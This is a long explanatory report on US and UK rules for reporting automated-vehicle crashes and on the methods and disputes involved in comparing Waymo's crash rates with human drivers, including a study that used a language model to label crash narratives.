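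The number of notices will depend on where officers patrol and what they choose to pursue. A company whose cars drive mostly downtown may receive more notices than a company whose cars drive on motorways, even if both break rules equally often. Officers also have to see the alleged violation, so footage from a school bus camera like Austin's may not be enough for a notice.

The federal government wants to test how automated vehicles behave before problems occur. In a July 2026 interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for national requirements on this behaviour. The agency would first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" to require, then set tests for them. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

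Morrison wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. Such standards suit behaviour with clear conditions, such as staying stopped while a school bus's lights flash. But the test day in Austin did not prevent further violations, even with seven buses and Waymo's own engineers. The original fault appeared only when the ADS judged that it was in a priority vehicle's way. A standard test could easily omit that situation, so a manufacturer could be certain of meeting the standard and still have cars that pass stopped school buses.

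Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard of driving. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This wording is similar to the existing test for careless driving, which is driving below the level expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's driving after the event, but regulators will have to apply the new standard to a whole system before they allow it on the road.

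The Act treats legality separately from safety. It requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so it can tolerate an occasional technical breach, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. The government began gathering evidence for the principles in June 2025, and it then planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

"Careful and competent" is also a higher standard than average human driving, because average crash rates include crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose human drivers average 4 crashes per million miles, and careful and competent ones average 2. An ADS that averaged 3 would be better than the average driver but would still fail the British standard.

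## Crash reports required by regulators

NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after seeing a news story, but it learns of crashes regularly through its Standing General Order (SGO), which requires 106 named companies to report them. The agency issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The amendments largely kept the definition of a crash but substantially changed which crashes companies must report and how quickly.

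### The definition clause by clause

The definition of a crash requires a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property. It sets no minimum force, so contact at walking pace counts if it leaves a scratch. An event without an impact is not a crash, however serious the harm. For example, the order does not require a report if a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and a passenger breaks a wrist against the seat in front.

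The impact must also result, or "allegedly" result, in damage, injury or death. How broadly "allegedly" applies depends on the order's term "notice", which NHTSA defines as information from any source and in any form, including news reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. If a pedestrian complains that a robotaxi hit her arm and bruised it, the company has five days to report the crash, even if its video shows that the car missed her by half a metre. The company can give its own version in the form's free-text narrative. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published as part of renewing the order, explains that verifying claims first would delay reports the agency wants while the evidence is fresh.

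A company has no duty to report a crash that it never hears about. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars, but had not designed its data collection programme to transmit crash data. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets much more closely, so this is mainly a problem with Level 2 reports. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that notice can come from any source, but this does not help when a company receives no notice at all.

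The final clause covers a car that contributes, or allegedly contributes, to someone else's crash without touching anything. In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco slowed to a stop in its lane while signalling left for a planned move into a turning lane. Two SUVs collided, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13056*, a copy of the federal report, describes the Waymo car as "alleged to have contributed". That allegation brought the crash within the definition, regardless of whether the car did contribute.

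The order also limits reporting to crashes on a "publicly accessible road", a phrase it does not define. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 977 separate incidents that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged that 88 (9%) had not happened on a public road. Their examples include a parking garage and a hotel driveway. Some of these crashes may still have met the order's condition, because the public can drive into many garages and hotel driveways.

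### Deadlines and thresholds

The second amendment, in force from 15 May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, as Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, explain. The third amendment replaced those rules on 16 June 2025. In this comparison, each crash belongs in the first row that fits it:

| Crash | ADS, May 2023 to June 2025 | ADS, now | Level 2, now |
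|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | One day | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | One day | Five days | Five days |
| An air bag deploys | Five days | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Five days | Five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS car hits something or is the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | No report |
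| Damage of $1,000 or less in any other crash | Monthly | No report | No report |

Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month, so a company that hears of a crash on 1 July has until 15 August. The five days are calendar days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) says the agency dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available at all times to meet it, while the agency often took several days to begin its follow-up.

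The amendment also changed the wording on vulnerable road users. The old rule covered any crash involving one, but the new rule requires a "strike", which the order explains as a vehicle hitting the person. A motorcyclist who rides into the back of a robotaxi arguably has not been struck by it. If the rider does not go to hospital, nobody needs a tow and the damage is below $1,000, a company could decide that it need not report the crash. This ambiguity matters because crashes like this prompted NHTSA's Zoox investigation.

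### What stopped being reportable

The exemption in the last row covers more than the bumps to stationary cars that NHTSA wanted to filter out. A robotaxi that cuts into a gap and gets hit also counts as a struck vehicle, so the crash no longer has to be reported if repairs cost $900. A low-damage crash between two other cars is also exempt, even if the robotaxi caused it by stopping in the wrong place.

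The rules also no longer cover some injuries. The older monthly rule, as NHTSA (2021) described it, covered crashes with "personal injury or property damage". The current monthly rule mentions only property damage, and the five-day rule requires a trip to hospital, unless the crash meets another of its criteria. For example, if a passenger's neck hurts after a rear-end collision that causes $600 of damage, but the passenger goes straight home, the injury no longer makes the crash reportable.

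In the release notes for its public safety data, Waymo (2025) expects the amendment not to change its count of crashes with any reported injury, because all of them will still meet the reporting requirements. The amendment's text does not guarantee this, but the gap in the count is probably small, since an impact that hurts someone will usually do more than $1,000 of damage to a car covered in sensors.

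The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's trade group, pointed out to NHTSA that those sensors also make the threshold easier to reach. In October 2025, a car waiting at a red light in San Francisco reversed into the stationary Waymo car behind it. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11956* shows that Waymo reported property damage and no injuries. If Waymo applied the rule strictly, it must have expected more than $1,000 of damage or a vehicle must have needed a tow.

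The order does not specify whether the damage threshold applies to the total or to each car. If a bump between two cars does $600 of damage to each, the total is over the threshold but neither repair bill is. "The property damage" most naturally means the total, but a company that counted only the damage to its own car would file fewer reports.

### Why the two series cannot be joined

The change on 16 June 2025 reduces some companies' counts much further than others'. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance in the same conditions:

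| | Fleet A, which brakes abruptly | Fleet B, which misjudges gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reportable under both rules because of their severity | 5 | 5 |
| Low-damage crashes in which the fleet's car hits something | 10 | 30 |
| Low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hits the fleet's car | 50 | 10 |
| Reports under the old rule | 65 | 45 |
| Reports under the new rule | 15 | 35 |

Fleet A has 44% more reports than fleet B under the old rule and less than half as many under the new one. The new count is better for finding cars that run into things, but it leaves out most of the evidence that fleet A brakes when it should not.

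Waymo calls the same problem an "asymmetric reporting requirement". No human crash data have this asymmetry, so the company stopped using a human benchmark for its rate of crashes that involve any damage or injury. It had already called that benchmark its least trustworthy, because nobody knows how many minor crashes human drivers leave unreported.

The break is hard to see in the totals because automated driving was growing so fast. Teoh and colleagues identified 977 incidents, or about 280 a year. NHTSA now expects 5,425 initial ADS reports a year (2,810 on the five-day deadline and 2,615 monthly), about 19 times as many, even though the rule is now narrower. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 39 million miles in 2024 to two million a week by October 2025, which explains part of the increase, but the forecast may also be too high.

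An analyst would need one fleet's mileage and low-damage crashes from before and after the date to measure the break directly. The federal files cannot supply the later crashes, because companies no longer have to report them. The analyst could instead apply the new rule to the old reports, but would have to guess repair costs from descriptions such as "minor damage". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, complained to NHTSA that this phrase sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windscreen (IIHS, 2026).

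Crashes with an air bag deployment are the most reliable to compare before and after the reporting rules changed, because they were reportable under both the old and new rules. The new form merges two air bag questions into one, but Waymo says the combined question collects the same information.

### Contacts at the edge of the definition

If a parking-gate arm comes down on a robotaxi's roof and scratches the paint or breaks, the contact counts as a crash under the reporting rules because the arm is property. Teoh and colleagues excluded a similar incident as not really a crash. The 2025 damage threshold does not exempt it, because the robotaxi is the only vehicle involved. A $50 scratch from a gate on a publicly accessible road is therefore reportable, even though a bump from the car behind that causes $900 of damage is not.

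The same reasoning applies to a kerb scrape, since a kerb is property and a scuffed wheel is damage. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, but Teoh and colleagues did not count this as a crash either. If the car leaves only a rubber mark that rain washes off, there is arguably no damage to report. The company has to decide how closely to inspect the wheel.

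It is unclear whether all road debris counts as "property". A mattress that fell off a lorry belongs to someone, but a fallen branch may not. If "property" means only things that someone owns, a robotaxi that cracks its radiator on an unowned branch has not had a crash. The damage threshold uses the wider word "object", but it only applies once the event qualifies as a crash. Since NHTSA wanted a broad definition with few judgement calls, a company should probably report hitting the branch.

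Whether a crash involving a passenger's door is reportable can depend on what was moving. If a passenger opens the door into a parked car and dents it, part of the robotaxi has struck another vehicle, so the company must report even $300 of damage. If a passing car hits the open door, the robotaxi is the struck vehicle, and the damage must exceed $1,000 to be reportable. If the door knocks a cyclist over and injures them, the company has five days to report the crash. The ADS did not open the door in any of these cases, though it may have contributed to the cyclist's injury by stopping beside a cycle lane. It counts as engaged if it was driving within the 30 seconds before the crash.

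Read literally, the definition covers some vandalism. If someone kicks the mirror off a waiting robotaxi, that person is a pedestrian, the kick is a physical impact, and the broken mirror is property damage. Because the robotaxi is the only vehicle involved, the company would have to file a monthly report whatever the mirror costs. Spray paint would not count, because there is no impact. A company could reasonably object that a vandal is not acting as a road user, but that is the sort of judgement NHTSA hoped to keep companies from making.

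Animals are neither vehicles nor people, so they are not vulnerable road users under the order. A pet is legally property, so killing one is property damage even if the car is unmarked. A deer has no owner, and it is unclear whether it counts as "another road user". Waymo seems to have reported at least some collisions with animals, because its release notes list three with small animals. It judged that each had changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which reflects the force on the car but not the harm to the animal.

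A tow for a sensor fault counts only if the crash "results in" the tow. If the bump behind the plastic bag knocked the sensor out of line, the company has five days to report it. If the sensor had already failed that morning, the tow doesn't count, and $600 of damage to the struck car doesn't require a report. A company can also avoid the tow by sending a technician to recalibrate the sensor at the roadside. A tow is therefore a much more reliable sign of severity for ordinary cars than for robotaxis. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) calls a tow "a reliable severity proxy"; the association represents state licensing agencies.

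A crash stays on the ADS's record even if a safety driver takes over two seconds before impact, because of the 30-second window. Teoh and colleagues also count a crash as automated driving when a person takes over at the last moment to try to avoid it. But they excluded 107 of the 977 incidents, or 11%, because a person had been driving for longer before the crash. IIHS wants the form to record whether the ADS or a person was driving immediately before impact, which would let analysts separate these cases without shortening the window.

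### Duplicates, redactions and penalties

The 977 incidents came from 1,692 records, so counting rows would have overstated the total by 73%. It would also have made Cruise look worse than Waymo's driverless service merely because of duplicate reports. General Motors owned Cruise, and both companies filed a report on every Cruise incident. Waymo's duplicates came partly from Transdev, the contractor that handled its test drivers, and so affected only its supervised driving.

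NHTSA gives multiple reports of the same crash a shared incident number, but warns that this number can be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle's details incorrectly. IIHS has asked for one up-to-date record per crash.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. They are supposed to mark only the words in the narrative that need protection, but IIHS found that some narratives were redacted in full. NHTSA withholds the marked text until its chief counsel rules on the request. The agency also removes personal information, including the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

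Losing the narrative matters most in borderline cases. The remaining fields may show that a car hit a fixed object at 3 mph, but not that the object was a gate arm coming down on its roof. Redaction can also hide much more serious events. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three crashes in which Tesla's Level 2 systems were reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Because of the 30-second window, a system reported as "engaged" may not have been driving at the moment of impact, so readers need the narrative to find out whether it was.

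Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, but that it will keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential. Waymo's own data files have included the dates and locations that NHTSA leaves out, which shows that more openness is possible.

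A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. One report that is 30 days late could cost up to $836,220. The maximum for a related series of violations is $139,356,994, or about 5,000 days at the top daily rate. A company may leave a question unanswered if it honestly cannot answer and explains why. It does not have to seek the missing information, so the penalties discourage it from hiding what it knows but give it little reason to find out more.

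### The 2026 renewal

The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third amendment. Federal agencies also need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect this kind of information, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to extend its approval by three years. The request received 14 comments from 11 people and organisations. Most supported the extension, but many wanted changes.

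Two commenters asked for a narrower definition. One of them was William Kenton Marsh, chief executive of Robo Shepherd. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026) calls "crash" a loaded term that includes events manufacturers cannot influence. He proposes replacing it with "Reportable ADS/ADAS Safety Incident", which would cover only events that the automation contributed to, failed to prevent or was able to mitigate. This would exclude fender benders and crashes in which others hit a stationary car.

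Marsh's version would be harder to apply. Companies would have to decide whether their own software could have mitigated each event, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. The exclusion for stationary cars applies only when the automation did not contribute, so it would still be disputable whether it covers the Waymo car that stopped in its lane. The proposal would widen reporting in one respect, by adding near-misses that the system should have avoided. Marsh also suggests measuring miles per unnecessary stop, but wrongly says that lower values mean fewer stops.

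The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted to exclude minor property damage from the definition of a crash and to end reporting of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. This would remove reports of vehicles hitting gate arms or scraping kerbs, along with reports of needless collisions such as a robotaxi driving into a parked car at 3 mph. The Alliance also wanted to end Level 2 reporting and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds.

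IIHS recommends aligning the reports with what human drivers tell the police, with a simpler procedure for minor crashes if NHTSA still wants those reported. This would have a similar effect to a new definition, which IIHS did not ask for. It would make comparisons easier without giving up the early warnings.

AAMVA objected that the order was already too narrow. It misread the threshold as requiring both damage above $1,000 and the ADS car to be the striking or only vehicle, when either condition is enough. But AAMVA was still right on its main point, that a pattern of minor crashes can be the first sign of a fault, even when other vehicles hit the ADS car. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise's braking drew on three crashes of this type.

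NHTSA made no changes. It said that minor crashes were less likely to produce useful information, and that it could still learn of problems from complaints and news reports. It defended the 30-second window partly on the grounds that changing it would make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order, although its own damage threshold had already made trends in minor crashes harder to compare. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen most of these arguments.

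### California's rule and the international one

California has required companies testing automated cars to report collisions on form OL316 since 2014. Teoh and colleagues describe the rule as covering any injury and any amount of property damage. The federal rule, the SGO, was similarly broad until June 2025. Since then, a rear-end collision causing $600 of damage has been reportable under California's older rule but not under the SGO, unless it meets another SGO criterion, such as a tow.

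If a company files both kinds of report, an analyst could use this difference to estimate how many crashes the federal threshold excludes, by matching the reports for the same city and months. But NHTSA is encouraging states to align their requirements with its own, and the Alliance wants a national system that would prohibit separate state reporting. If California adopted the federal threshold, analysts would lose this comparison, which is the most obvious outside check on the threshold.

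The Alliance took its five-second window from what it calls the European Union's parameters. The text it quotes is from UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance that a human must supervise. Manufacturers that become aware of a "safety-critical occurrence" must report it "as soon as practical" to the authority that approved the vehicle if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The quoted clause gives no dollar threshold, so which occurrences must be reported depends on what counts as safety-critical.

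Suppose a safety driver brushes the brake pedal, switches the ADS off without noticing, and drifts into a parked car eight seconds later. The SGO counts this as an ADS crash, but a rule with a five-second window would exclude it, even though the handover was the problem.

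## Matching robotaxi crash reports to human crash records

To compare robotaxis with human drivers, an analyst has to combine two different sets of records. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost every crash to NHTSA, even minor ones. People often don't tell the police about crashes, even ones they are supposed to report, partly because they fear higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites federal estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone are never reported to the police.

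Suppose a robotaxi fleet and a group of human drivers each have ten damage-only crashes and one injury crash per million miles. The company reports all 11 of its crashes. By the federal estimates, police record only about 4.7 of the human drivers' 11, so the robotaxis appear to crash more than twice as often even though the two rates are the same.

The three main remedies are to add an estimate of the crashes missing from human records, keep only crashes severe enough that people usually report them, or read each robotaxi report and judge whether a person would have called the police.

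### Adding the crashes people do not report

If 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported, dividing the police count by 0.4 gives the estimated total. For injury crashes, the divisor is 0.68. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo calculated human crash rates for the areas where Waymo drives, including versions with this correction. Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared these rates with Waymo's crash rates over its first 7.14 million driverless miles.

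In San Francisco, where Waymo's cars had driven 1.76 million of those miles, the choice of comparison reversed the result:

| What the comparison counts | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, with unreported human crashes added | 16.5 | 10.5 | 57% higher |
| The same, without Waymo crashes below 1 mph delta-v | 8.0 | 10.5 | 24% lower |
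| All crashes, against ride-hail drivers in cars with recording equipment | 19.4 | 64.9 | 70% lower |
| Crashes with a police report | 1.7 | 5.9 | 71% lower |

Chance could explain the first two differences, though only just for the first. Waymo's rate is higher in the third row because that comparison includes contacts with parked Waymo cars. The ride-hail figure is too high for a fair comparison because it includes events such as kerb strikes that cause no damage. The second row excludes the gentlest contacts from Waymo's figure only, so it shows how much those contacts matter but isn't a fair comparison.

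The first row depends heavily on the 60% estimate. The police-reported human rate of 5.86 consists of 3.98 for injury crashes and 1.88 for damage-only crashes. Keeping the injury correction fixed and changing only the damage-only correction gives:

| Damage-only crashes assumed unreported | Estimated human rate | Waymo's 16.5 is |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.5 | 57% higher |
| 69.7% | 12.0 | 37% higher |
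| 84% | 17.6 | 6% lower |

Waymo's safety data page gives 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and credits both to the same federal study. The 84% comes from a smaller study based on SHRP 2's recordings of everyday driving. That study used a narrower definition of an unreported crash, so its figure can't directly replace the other two. The two crash rates would be equal if the unreported share were about 82%.

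Kusano and colleagues suspect that 60% is too low for California, because its police records contain unusually few damage-only crashes per injury crash. If they are right, the human rate in San Francisco is higher than 10.5. They judge the comparison of all crashes inconclusive, which seems right.

The police-reported comparison needs no such correction, as long as the police are as likely to record a robotaxi's crash as anyone else's. Across all locations, Waymo had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.68, so Waymo's rate was 55% lower. Kusano and colleagues first reported that Waymo's injury crash rate was 85% lower, then changed the figure to 80% in a later version of the paper. One additional injury crash would explain the change, so seven million miles was too little driving to measure the injury rate precisely.

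### Keeping only severe crashes

Waymo now emphasises injuries and air bag deployments, which people are less likely to leave unreported. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
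| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Only the human injury rate in the first row includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. An error in the correction could therefore change the size of the gap, but Waymo's rate would still be lower.

The last row has a subtler mismatch. For human drivers, Waymo counts every crash in which the police graded someone K (killed) or A (suspected serious injury). For its own crashes, it requests a police report only if its federal report lists the injury as serious or fatal. Waymo could list a passenger's simple forearm fracture as "moderate" in the federal report, and the police could grade it A. Waymo's count would then leave out that crash, although it would include a human driver's crash with the same police grade.

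This probably doesn't change the conclusion either. Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. In the institute's sample of crashes from all companies, 13 involved a moderate injury and 6 a serious one. If Waymo's crashes had the same mix and the police graded every moderate injury A, its count of serious crashes would rise to about 10, still more than 80% below the human figure.

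Counting only severe crashes also hides some undesirable behaviour. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). A count of severe crashes would include one event whether the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian or stopped at once.

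### Judging each report

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety took the third approach in July 2026. They classed a crash as police-reportable if they judged that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police had the car carried no expensive sensors and no company's name on its side.

The study began with the 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. It excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes. It also excluded two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

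All three authors took part in the coding. A label stood if two of them agreed, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They treated any crash with an air bag deployment as police-reportable. They judged that a crash would probably not have led to a police report if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They labelled 80 of the 736 crashes "yes", 79 "maybe" and 577 "no".

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate, so the comparison covers its roughly 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Human drivers in the same urban areas covered 222 billion miles. Both totals leave out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The institute counted "maybe" as "yes", which works against Waymo, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be from 60% to 75%.

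The study's tables also show what other choices would have given. The sample has 372 incidents with no driver or remote operator listed. All of them involved Waymo, and the authors labelled 25 "yes", 39 "maybe" and 308 "no":

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
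| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair because it compares all the crashes Waymo reported with only the human crashes reported to the police. Adjusting the human rate with federal estimates of unreported crashes would raise it from 4.06 to about 8.6, and Waymo's rate of 7.4 would be 14% below that.

The other two rows differ by a factor of more than two, so the size of the reduction depends a lot on the "maybe" crashes. It is much more certain that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate. To match the human rate, Waymo would need about 203 police-reportable crashes, which would mean that 139 of the 308 crashes labelled "no" were labelled wrongly.

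Teoh and colleagues checked their labels against signs of police involvement in the reports. The police were involved in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes, which supports the labels. The percentages also imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 counted as "yes" or "maybe", so they don't support the paper's suggestion that its method overestimates police-reported crashes. An officer may attend without filing a crash report, so the number of police-reported crashes could be below 180. But if 16% of Waymo's "no" crashes also belonged in the count, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, or 44% below the human rate.

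### Differences between cities and types of crash

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate.

The San Francisco result depends on which area's human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, but the institute's human rate of 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Scanlon and colleagues' rate for San Francisco County alone is 5.86. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% lower than the urban-area rate but 73% lower than the county rate. The two human rates also cover different years and vehicle types, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap between them.

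The institute used the larger area because it is easy to define and has standard mileage data, which makes it convenient for studying many cities. In San Francisco, however, this choice probably understates Waymo's advantage. The Phoenix comparison may overstate it, by a smaller amount, because Arizona's damage threshold for police reports was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so more minor human crashes enter its records.

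The difference from human drivers also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often, although chance could explain that difference. The institute found no reduction in crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, which is 19% more per mile than human drivers, but three crashes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Waymo's own data, which cover more than five times the distance, show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

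The largest improvement is at intersections. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the follow-up study by Waymo's researchers, found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

### Using a language model to read the reports

Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because the number of reports is growing faster than people can read them. In a study published in November 2026, Jang instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read each narrative and answer a similar question about whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The model started from "no" and could move up only if the narrative included a reason, such as an injury, a deployed air bag or broken glass.

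The model labelled 26.8% of crashes "yes" or "maybe" in a sample that Jang selected to match the institute's, compared with the institute's 21.6%. Part of the gap may come from Jang's instructions, which counted any complaint of pain and any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as police-reportable, whereas the institute judged many of these too minor. If the share of Waymo's crashes counted as police-reportable rose in the same proportion, Waymo's rate would be about 61% below the human rate instead of 68%.

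Similar totals can hide errors in individual labels, so Jang also made controlled changes to 50 narratives. When the change added a good reason to call the police, such as an injury, the model raised its label in at least 94% of cases where it could. Irrelevant changes should not have affected the label, but they did in about 18% of cases. Renaming the company changed 14% of labels, and adding damage only to sensors changed 31%, despite instructions to ignore such damage.

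That error rate is high for judging a particular crash. It matters less for a total, because some errors cancel out, but irrelevant details could still bias a comparison between companies that write their reports differently.

The model also could not use facts that a company left out of its narrative. It labelled air bag deployment "no" in 20 of the 112 crashes where one occurred, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the air bag. The institute avoided this problem by taking air bag deployments from a separate field on the form. Companies' wording also caused errors. The contact points showed that the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model labelled it that way in only 7, even though it was instructed to ignore fault. Jang therefore used the contact points to decide which vehicle struck the other.

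### The problem with tows

Jang also tried a definition that needed less judgement. A crash belonged to the severity group if it involved a visible injury or worse (at least B on the police scale), an air bag deployment or a tow. This looks objective, but the size of the group depends on whose tow counts:

| Tows that count | Crashes, 2021 to 2026 | Crashes, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle's | 1,052 | 243 |
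| Only the other vehicle's | 384 | 119 |
| None | 319 | 103 |
| All crashes in the data | 2,450 | 828 |

Companies often tow robotaxis even after a minor collision. Only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Differences in damage are unlikely to explain this gap, because the ADS vehicle is usually the one hit, often while standing still. Kusano and colleagues had already excluded tow-aways from their comparison because robotaxis are often towed after minor collisions.

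Changing which vehicles' tows count toward the severity group can reverse a finding. Same-direction sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share of ADS crashes as of human crashes when any vehicle's tow counts, but only about a third as large a share when just the other vehicle's tow counts. Crashes while backing up go from 10.3 times the human share to zero, since all of them qualified only through a tow of the ADS vehicle.

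### The problem with empty vehicles

About half of the driverless vehicles in these crashes had nobody aboard to injure. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared, and in 66% of the human-driven crashes. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, someone was injured in 44% of crashes. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles therefore shrinks the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the original gap.

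This adjustment is approximate because robotaxis carrying customers may have different kinds of crash from empty ones, which may be travelling to a depot at night.

The institute's data allow a similar correction to the injury rate. The institute found 14 injury crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, a rate 81% below the human one. In seven more crashes, it was unknown whether anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes reduces the difference to 72%. These 21 crashes include 15 of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo car, but only 6 of the 31 with nobody aboard. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes, and the rate would be 61% below the human one.

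Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that air bag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument, because if empty cars explained most of the benefit, injury crashes should have fallen much more than air bag crashes. Without the correction for unreported injuries, injury crashes fell slightly less.

### Findings that survive every definition

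Jang accepted a difference between ADS and human crashes only if it held under all the definitions of severity, all the rules about tows and both ways of identifying driverless vehicles. Two differences in the mix of crashes passed:

- **Turning across another vehicle's path.** These crashes, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones.
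- **Single-vehicle crashes.** Their share was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

These ranges use the wider definition of driverless operation, which includes Cruise's cars. The finding on single-vehicle crashes is stronger than the one on turns across another vehicle's path, because a separate field in the reports identifies many single-vehicle crashes, and correcting the model's errors makes the difference larger. No field identifies the turns, so that finding relies more on the model's reading of the reports.

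A third result also held under every definition of severity. ADS vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If robotaxis are rear-ended more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio would make them look better at avoiding the vehicle ahead than they are.

Jang sees no sign of this bias, because ADS vehicles in rear-end crashes were not unusually likely to be stationary at impact. This check is weak because a car that brakes for a plastic bag may still be moving when the driver behind hits it. The institute's rates are better evidence. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, so the low ratio must come mainly from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

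A crash type's share of all crashes cannot show whether robotaxis crash more or less often overall, because that share falls whenever other types become more common. However, Jang's method doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any.

### The dispute between Cummings and Waymo's researchers

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, takes a much less favourable view of Waymo. *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports her results for California from December 2021 to November 2023. Waymo had about 10 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.24 for average human drivers and nearly 14 for ride-hail drivers. Cruise and Zoox had rates as high as 30 and 40.

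Kusano and colleagues had already criticised a study by Cummings, which found that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate. They objected that the study compared every contact Waymo reported with only police-reported human crashes, and that it mixed driverless cars with supervised ones. They showed that making the same mismatched comparison with their own data would give the same result, because Waymo's rate for all reported contacts, 16.5, is four times the national police-reported rate of 4.10.

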